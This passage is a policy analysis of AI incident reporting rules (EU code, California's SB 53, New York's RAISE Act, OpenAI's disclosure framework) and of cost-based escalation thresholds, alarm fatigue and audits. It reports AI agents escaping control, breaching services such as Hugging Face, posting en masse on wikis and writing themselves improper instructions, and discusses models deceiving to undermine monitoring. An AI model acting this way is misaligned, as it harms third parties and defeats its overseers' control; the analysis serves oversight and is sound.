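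OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's text is narrower. If a rival releases such a model without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only if it announces the change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework still isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

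Vague rules may also be legally safer for a company. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to pause at a stated score is much easier to break than a promise to consider pausing.

Much therefore depends on the people who interpret the rules. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

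Discretion can also lead a company to do more than its rules require. In September, OpenAI stopped training for 11 days after an incident, though no threshold in its framework required it to. Those thresholds concern what a model is capable of, and the incident changed no model's rating.

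## Reporting rules: what starts the clock and how a first report is revised

AI companies decide for themselves how to respond to most incidents, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September 2026, but laws increasingly determine whether they must report them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, describes timely reports as essential for keeping public authorities informed of new risks. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

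OpenAI added its own rules on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The company becomes aware of a serious incident involving its model | The company discovers a "critical safety incident" | The company determines that a critical safety incident has happened | An employee flags a case, and staff decide to disclose it |
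| Deadline | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed limit for complex cases |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in 24-hour cases | The state's Department of Financial Services | The public |
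| What the first report can leave open | Facts the company has not yet established | The cause, the full extent and the number of people harmed | The same as in California | Behaviour that OpenAI has not yet explained or fixed |
| Follow-up reports | Required every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional | Not among the required contents | An early notice is optional |

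The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* is the source for the EU deadlines in the table and reports that OpenAI has signed the full code. The code has separate deadlines for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the contents of a New York report, which match California's four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

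### One incident under four rules

Suppose that on 11 June 2027, when all four rules apply, an agent copies records from another company's server. The agent's developer finds out on 11 August but doesn't learn whether the copying hurt anyone until 11 October.

| Rule | First report due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 16 August | A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody knows the resulting harm |
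| SB 53 | 26 October, or never | The event counts only if it turns out to have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| RAISE Act | 14 October, or never | The test is probably similar to California's, with a 72-hour deadline |
| OpenAI's framework | 19 August, 27 August or no fixed date | The deadline depends on how much investigation the case needs |

Under the EU code, the developer would have to file a report almost two months before the harm was clear, then update it by 13 September and again by 11 October. If the authorities did not consider the breach serious, the 15-day deadline for serious harm would apply instead, and the first report might not be due until 26 October.

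California's date is also open to argument. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a regulator could claim that the developer discovered the incident in August, when it found the copying, and should have reported by 26 August. The company would reply that an event without known injuries was not yet a critical safety incident. If the October findings showed only a loss of private data, or $10 million in damage, the developer would not have to report the event to California.

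The OpenAI dates are based on the assumption that the company starts counting on the day of discovery. Because the event involved another company, OpenAI would probably treat it as a complex case, which has no deadline.

### A clock that starts when the company knows

All these legal deadlines run from the moment the company knows something, so they don't shorten the detection delay, which is 61 days in the example. If the event clearly qualified on the day of discovery, a 72-hour deadline would require a report by day 64 and a 15-day deadline by day 76. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save at most 12 days, while halving the detection delay would save about 30. The deadline would have mattered even less for Anthropic's fourth incident, which took seven months to detect.

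When the reporting clock starts could matter more than how many days it allows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes New York's clock as starting when a company determines that an incident has happened, and California's as starting when the company discovers it. That description predates the final text, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final law kept New York's 72-hour deadline. A company controls how long it investigates before making a determination. If it takes more than 12 days after discovery, its New York report will be due later than its California report.

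If the deadline to report runs from when a company learns of an incident, the company can also have a reason not to look for incidents. Each old incident that OpenAI finds in its 50 petabytes of records could create a new duty to report, but a company that never searches its records has no deadline to meet for incidents it hasn't found.

SB 53 reduces this incentive but does not remove it. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection, investigation and reports to outsiders. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Members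 of the public can report incidents too, and the act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. But the act sets no minimum for how much a company must search for incidents.

Lawmakers could instead start the clock when a company first has facts that should alert it. For the Hugging Face breach, the clock might then have started with the monitoring alert on 27 June instead of on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack, instead of on 4 August. But regulators would have to judge with hindsight what an alert should have meant to the people who saw it, and companies might respond by generating fewer alerts.

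### A trigger that needs confirmed harm

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
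- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only deception is reportable without any injury or damage, and even then the act excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

The state's lawsuit shows how narrow the reporting requirement is. It alleges 80 or more losses of control. Some may have involved reportable deception, but the others were probably not reportable, since no public account describes an injury. Even a correct official count of critical safety incidents could therefore be a poor measure of how often companies lose control of their models.

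The act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes theft of a model's weights if it damages property. A theft that cost a company millions but injured nobody would meet that definition and still not have to be reported.

The EU code also has a gap. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and The Next Web argues that this was neither clearly a serious breach nor a serious harm. OpenAI could have believed in good faith that it had no duty to report the posts, although they were an early sign of what its agents would do elsewhere.

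### What OpenAI discloses

The wiki episode led to OpenAI's framework. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts that OpenAI officials knew about the posts and chose not to disclose them. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had previously often waited to disclose cases until it could collect several into one report.

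Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case to the safety and alignment teams. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to make it public. They then put the case on one of three tracks. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, go on a slower track.

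Fried and Sabin report that the framework favours disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that OpenAI may issue a first notice while an investigation of the behaviour continues. Each report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next.

The weakness is that OpenAI's staff decide what is worth disclosing. Employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. Until it has them, outsiders can't tell whether an unreported case failed to meet the standard or OpenAI preferred not to publish it.

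The tracks depend on how much investigation an incident needs, not on its severity, and serious incidents often need the most. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. That breach, OpenAI's worst known incident, would therefore have had no deadline, while an incident in which a model quietly uploaded a file in order to cite it could have had a six-day deadline.

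OpenAI marked two of its October disclosures as critical, but the coverage of the framework describes no rule for assigning a severity label or for reconsidering it when new facts arrive. Such a rule matters because a label that OpenAI chooses at the start of an investigation is itself early evidence. One solution would be to mark the harm as known or potential, as one scheme for public incident databases does, and to set a date for reviewing that label.

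OpenAI warned that its first six reports were not a full account and did not reflect the range or severity of the cases the framework covers. They give a lower bound on the number of cases, but not a rate. The number also depends on whether one counts reports or occasions, because one report covers 27 separate occasions on which a model wrote itself improper instructions.

### Correcting the first report

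The Hugging Face breach shows how much an early report can miss. A report due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI made the connection, could have left out the accounts on four other services that the company announced on 28 July. A 15-day report, due on 4 August, could have included those accounts but probably not the number of agents involved, which became public on 26 August.

The EU code requires updates every four weeks, which would bring such findings to the regulator. SB 53 only permits updates (a developer "may file an amended report"), so the first version could remain the state's only record. This matters less when a company publishes what it learns, as OpenAI did in August. If the company says nothing further, a regulator who expects updates has a reason to ask for one.

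Reports that overstate harm also need correcting. If amendments are optional, a company that reports an injury later found to have had another cause can leave the mistake uncorrected. That could inflate the anonymised yearly summary of reviewed incidents that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish from January 2027.

### Objections to early reporting

One objection is that early reports will often be wrong. Within a day, Anthropic had to correct the speed it had claimed for the 2025 espionage campaign, and it later abandoned its first explanation of break-ins by its own models. A deadline of a few days makes mistakes more likely. But California's first report needs only four basic items, so a company can meet the deadline without guessing the cause or scale. The greater danger is that readers treat a preliminary figure as final.

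Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them, which is reasonable, since California says the figure of 80 in its lawsuit came from OpenAI itself. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither provision prevents the state from using the reported facts in court. But a company that stays silent also takes a risk, because outsiders may find the incident first. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after others had reported them publicly.

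Publishing details too early could help other attackers, particularly if the weakness hasn't been fixed. The EU and California avoid this by having reports sent to officials, and OpenAI allows itself to delay details for security or legal reasons. But secrecy prevents other possible victims from checking whether the same thing happened to them. Researchers made this complaint about Anthropic's 2025 report. A company could reduce the problem by privately warning the organisations at risk before it publishes anything.

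A broad trigger could swamp regulators with minor cases. Anthropic's automated search flagged millions of records to find four severe incidents, so a rule that required a report for every flag would be useless. SB 53's very narrow definition avoids this problem but misses most of the events that might warn of worse ones. A middle course would require immediate reports of serious breaches, even when the harm is unknown, and a regular summary of milder cases grouped by type. How broad the trigger should be depends partly on how much work it takes to review reports that turn out not to matter.

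### Amendments and enforcement

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It brought some key definitions, including that of catastrophic risk, closer to California's and let a new office in the Department of Financial Services make further rules. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power, so a future federal rule could let a company follow one standard in both states.

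The most prominent legal action so far is California's suit against OpenAI. The state seeks a penalty per violation far below SB 53's maximum, which suggests that its claims rest on other laws. SB 53 requires smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents too, but its penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers. This requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so nobody has a duty to check whether that definition is too narrow.

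## How large the correction should be, and what too large a one costs

Later evidence raised some of the early figures from 2025 and 2026 and lowered others. The table compares nine cases. For capability tests, the closest counterpart to peak severity is how much a model can do or help people do.

| Case | First evidence | Later evidence | What moved | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | One breach, July 2026 | At least ten older incidents by October, more than 80 alleged in November | Number and scope up, peak severity unchanged | People searched old records |
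| Anthropic's agents | Three break-ins | Four | Number up | The first search had missed some records |
| GTG-1002's victims | Technology companies and government agencies | Critical infrastructure too | Scope up slightly | Further findings, or new labels for the same victims |
| GTG-1002's speed | Thousands of requests per second | Often several per second | Peak down | Anthropic corrected an error |
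| GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Peak up | OpenAI changed two settings |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Critical level not ruled out | Working attacks on well-protected software | Peak up | OpenAI tested for longer |
| AI in ransomware | 80% of attacks | About 20% without the groups whose sources never mention AI | Number down | The researchers counted whole groups |
| AI help for novices in the laboratory | 27% forecast to finish the core tasks | 5.2% finished | Peak down | Forecasts overestimated the help |
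| Chatbots and self-harm in the OECD monitor | 77 entries for 2025 | Three cases | Number down | Repeats and general commentary |

Figures mostly rose when someone had confirmed the first cases but nobody had yet searched the remaining records or tried a better test. They fell when the first figure rested on something nobody had checked item by item, such as a label for a whole criminal group, a forecast or a set of database entries. Anthropic's first account of GTG-1002 contained both kinds of evidence. Its handful of confirmed break-ins has held up, but the claimed speed has not.

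To predict whether a count will be revised up or down, it therefore helps to know whether anyone has checked the individual cases and how much of the record has been searched. A count will probably rise if its cases were checked but the search was small. If the cases weren't checked, the count could rise or fall, and multiplying it to account for missed cases also multiplies its errors.

The severity of the worst known incident has changed much less than the number of incidents, so the correction to a count is a poor guide to how much to correct an estimate of severity.

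The later evidence is also incomplete. Even the count of published incidents varies. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28, while other coverage of the suit gives 27. Outsiders also keep finding traces of the agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found OpenAI's agents on more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents made close to 30 edits.

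We can't estimate a general multiplier from these cases because they aren't a representative sample. They attracted attention largely because later evidence changed the first account, and first reports that turn out to be right rarely make news. The number of OpenAI incidents known to predate its July announcement grew about tenfold, Anthropic's count grew by a third, and the ransomware figure fell by about three-quarters. An average of these changes would depend almost entirely on which cases we included.

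### When the evidence justifies escalating

An escalation rule can do without a general multiplier if it compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an event is severe and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Let C_M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse things turn out if responders ignore a severe event than if they escalate. Escalating then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_M. Escalating is cheaper when

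p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. At that probability, 20 out of 21 escalations would be false alarms, yet escalating would be no worse than waiting. A high proportion of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a rule is too cautious.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

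Weather forecasters write the same rule using C, the cost of protecting against an event, and L, the loss if the event strikes without protection. They act when the probability exceeds C/L. This is equivalent because a false alarm wastes C and a miss costs L − C more than acting would have. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, describes C/L ratios of 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. Those ratios imply that a miss is between 4 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so 20 is within the typical range.

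The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) tested a range of thresholds instead of using C/L directly, because C/L is optimal only with perfect calibration. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against what happened, but people deciding about AI have a few dozen escalations at most and often don't know whether those were necessary.

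The costs are uncertain too, and they differ between places. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) describes a system that warns when a bridge may fail. The system warns earlier, with more false alarms, if its designers give more weight to deaths and reconstruction, and later if they give more weight to traffic disruption. The paper therefore presents its best warning threshold as conditional on the assumed costs and doesn't recommend it for all bridges.

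### Five confirmed cases and an alert level of 50

Under the cost rule, the correction for missing evidence should be applied to p. Suppose a regulator raises its alert level once at least 50 incidents of some kind have happened, and it knows of five. It has used older cases to roughly estimate the share of such incidents that are found.

| Share found | Probability | Implied total | Reaches 50? |
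|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 250 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.3 | 50 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5 | 10 | No |

If the five known cases are real, the chance that the total has reached 50 is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If 30% of first reports like these turn out to be false, the chance is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Both are far above 4.8%, the threshold for escalating when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so in that case the regulator should escalate. At 0.35, it should escalate as long as a miss is more than about 1.9 times as bad.

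The estimate is fragile because the middle row is exactly at the alert level. If the level were 60, the chance after allowing for false reports would drop from 0.35 to 0.14. The decision would stay the same, so in this case the regulator doesn't need a very precise figure for the share found.

A single multiplier would be less useful. The probability-weighted average of the implied totals is 70, or 14 times the known count, but 50 of that 70 comes from the least likely row, and there is an even chance that the total is only ten. The average could also lead to too little caution. If the alert level were 100, a regulator relying on the average would wait, although the chance of exceeding 100 would be 0.14, about three times the threshold.

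### What overcorrection costs

Lowering the threshold further catches a few more severe events but adds many false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system produces 1,000 signals, of which 20 are severe. A moderate rule escalates 95% of the severe signals and 10% of the others. A more sensitive rule escalates 99% of the severe signals and 30% of the others. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

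| Rule | Severe signals caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Moderate rule | 19 | 98 | 118 |
| Sensitive rule | 19.8 | 294 | 298 |
| Escalate everything | 20 | 980 | 980 |

The sensitive rule adds 0.8 catches and 196 false alarms, or 245 false alarms per additional catch. It is worth using only if a miss is more than 245 times as bad as a false alarm. The moderate rule is the best of the four if a miss is between about 5 and 245 times as bad as a false alarm, so a regulator can choose it without knowing the ratio precisely.

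The top row shows why a warning system needs to be fairly good to be worth having. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) makes the related point that financial crises are so rare that a policymaker with an imperfect model could easily do better by always predicting calm, unless she cares much more about missed crises than about false alarms.

Some people would put the ratio for an AI catastrophe in the thousands. The sensitive rule would then be better than the moderate one, and above a ratio of about 3,400 the regulator should escalate everything. This is the best argument for a very large correction, but it holds only if people respond to the 300th alarm as carefully as to the first.

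Evidence from hospitals suggests that people respond less reliably to warnings when most of them need no action. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care units generate about 820 alarms per patient each day, and more than 80% of them need no action. Staff who hear so many alarms become desensitised and may respond late or not at all, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore alarms or inappropriately turn them off. The US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

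Estimates of how many alarms are needless vary widely. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* puts the share of false or insignificant alarms at 80% to 99%. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9% were properly triggered. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since an alarm can detect a real change that needs no response. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites the FDA's total of 566 alarm-related deaths, which may include deaths with causes other than alarm fatigue.

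In the example above, the sensitive rule loses its advantage if fatigue from the extra alarms leads staff to overlook just over 4% of the severe signals it flags. Its 19.8 catches would then fall below the moderate rule's 19. With more false alarms and more misses than the moderate rule, it would be worse however bad a miss is.

The comparison with nurses fits staff who review automated alerts at an AI company better than it fits a government that decides a few times a year whether to suspend a model. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect companies to find it harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts as AI systems grow. No public evidence shows that fatigue played a part when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

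Governments can also lose trust by treating a precaution as having no downside, because they then have no reason to hold it back. In the model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), an analyst who may ignore costs below a certain size would immediately issue the most serious alert whose costs are below that size. The alert level would then be high whatever the evidence, so people would learn nothing from it.

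False alarms also take up the time of people who could be looking for real incidents. If each one took four hours to resolve, the sensitive rule's 196 additional false alarms would take 784 hours, or about 20 working weeks. A company-wide response takes far more time. If OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work because of a false alarm rather than a real breach, it would have taken them off other work for nothing.

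A large correction can also encourage companies to hide incidents. Suppose a company has had 50 incidents and reports 25 of them, so the right multiplier is two. A regulator that multiplies every report by five will estimate 125 incidents. If the company then reports only ten, the estimate falls to the correct 50, but the regulator loses the details of 15 incidents. A fixed multiplier is also unfair to companies that search hard for incidents, since a careful search leaves fewer undiscovered.

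Finally, several people may each add a margin without knowing that the others have done so. A tester doubles an estimate to allow for weak elicitation, a company's risk team doubles it to allow for unreported cases, and a regulator doubles it again to be safe. The final estimate is eight times the original, so a regulator who applies the 4.8% threshold will escalate when the original estimate was only 0.6%. That would be the right threshold if a miss were 167 times as bad as a false alarm, but perhaps nobody involved believes that.

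The same thing happens with upper estimates. Suppose three independent sources of error have equal spreads and follow normal distributions, and three people each use a 95% upper estimate for one of them. The true total then has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the sum of their estimates, not 5%. The margin can also be left out entirely, if everyone assumes that somebody else has added it.

### Published proposals for AI thresholds

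Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are "escalate" (international coordination), "alert" (sharing information or offering support) and "discard" (no international response). Of the ten incidents they tested, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The 2025 espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation.

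Gomez and colleagues propose escalating three kinds of incident before anyone confirms harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. The proposal would close a gap in laws such as SB 53, whose triggers mostly require injury or damage.

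The immediate trigger could also cause the overcorrection described above. Taken literally, it might apply to each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges, although some may have been brief and harmless. A later criterion groups incidents with a shared cause, which could reduce them to a few clusters, but the immediate trigger comes first. Avoiding overcorrection therefore depends largely on defining loss of control narrowly. The ten trials can't show how often the criteria would cause needless escalation, because Gomez and colleagues chose documented incidents and were looking for ones that current rules miss.

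Gomez and colleagues address triggers that never switch off. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Escalating whenever such harm exists would mean escalating permanently, which Gomez and colleagues say would make escalation meaningless, but ignoring the harm would mean missing a serious problem. They suggest setting a normal level of harm and escalating when it rises beyond a stated tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously. They would also have to reset the normal level whenever detection improves, or better monitoring would look like a sudden increase in harm.

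In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that many companies' thresholds for hacking rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They recommend estimating the risk with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors by probabilities and update the result as evidence arrives. Such a network could supply the probability p in the cost rule, but people would still have to decide how bad a miss is.

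The network's output is only as good as its evidence. The paper's introduction repeats Anthropic's 80–90% estimate for the GTG-1002 campaign. A network that used this figure without allowing for the objections to it would probably overestimate how much attackers can already automate.

### Correcting at lower cost

A regulator or company can act on weaker evidence if it makes false alarms less harmful. One way is a provisional alert level, which takes effect immediately and ends on a set date unless someone renews it with reasons. An unnecessary escalation that ends after a month might do a twelfth as much harm as one that lasts a year, which would lower the threshold for acting from 4.8% to about 0.4%. This reduction depends on a month being long enough to find out whether the event is severe.

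A month was enough for OpenAI to confirm that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, but it would have been far too short for Anthropic to detect its fourth break-in. The expiry date should therefore depend on how long the relevant evidence usually takes to appear. The level also should not lapse until someone has completed a specified search, because otherwise a company could end its restrictions without looking for evidence.

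Starting with reversible steps has a similar effect. Suppose a small step, such as preserving records and pausing one test, costs 0.1 when it proves unnecessary and prevents half the damage of a severe event. With a full false alarm still costing 1 and a miss 20, the best policy has three parts:

- below a probability of about 1%, do nothing beyond normal monitoring
- between about 1% and 8%, take the small step
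- above about 8%, escalate fully

Without the small step, the threshold for full escalation was 4.8%. Adding the step lets responders act earlier and wait longer before full escalation. But a reversible step can still do harm if it stops people from learning more, as Anthropic's pause in outside hacking tests may have done.

Random audits improve the estimate of the share of incidents found. An auditor looks for missed incidents in a random sample of records that the monitoring system did not flag. These audits matter because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

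Audits work much better for common problems than for rare ones. Anthropic's widened search left about 472 million records unflagged. If auditors checked 3,000 of them and found nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of missed incidents below one in 1,000, so there could still be up to about 470,000. To be 95% confident that there were fewer than five, the auditors would have to check about 45% of the records, more than 200 million, and find nothing. Sampling more heavily from tests with internet access, where severe incidents are more likely, would help. Even so, random audits are mainly useful for estimating how many milder cases a company has missed.

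Staff should also write down why they downgrade an alert and what would make them reopen it. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week after the 27 June alert did not know about the agents' message board. A note that identified the board and set a condition for reopening the case, such as any further disruption from the same test, might have helped them connect the two events.

The same practice would suit an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A reviewer who read that reason would know to look again if someone confirmed that it was. At 15 minutes each, writing notes for the moderate rule's 98 false alarms would take about 25 hours. That is manageable, but automated searches can flag millions of records, so the requirement should cover only alerts that a person has reviewed.

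Stating the whole correction once would avoid stacked margins. Testers and investigators would pass on their best estimates with ranges, and one office would apply the allowance for the harm a miss would do. That office could publish the figures it used, so that anyone who disagreed could see which one to dispute. In the example with five confirmed cases, it could publish four: the five cases, the 30% chance that such reports are false, the resulting 35% chance that the total has reached 50, and the 4.8% threshold with the 20-to-1 ratio behind it.

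A single stated margin is also easier to change. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes the escalation threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", which people must be able to adjust as the stakes rise. If a more dangerous model led the office to treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 20 times, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to about 1%, and nobody would need to change the estimate of how many incidents had happened.
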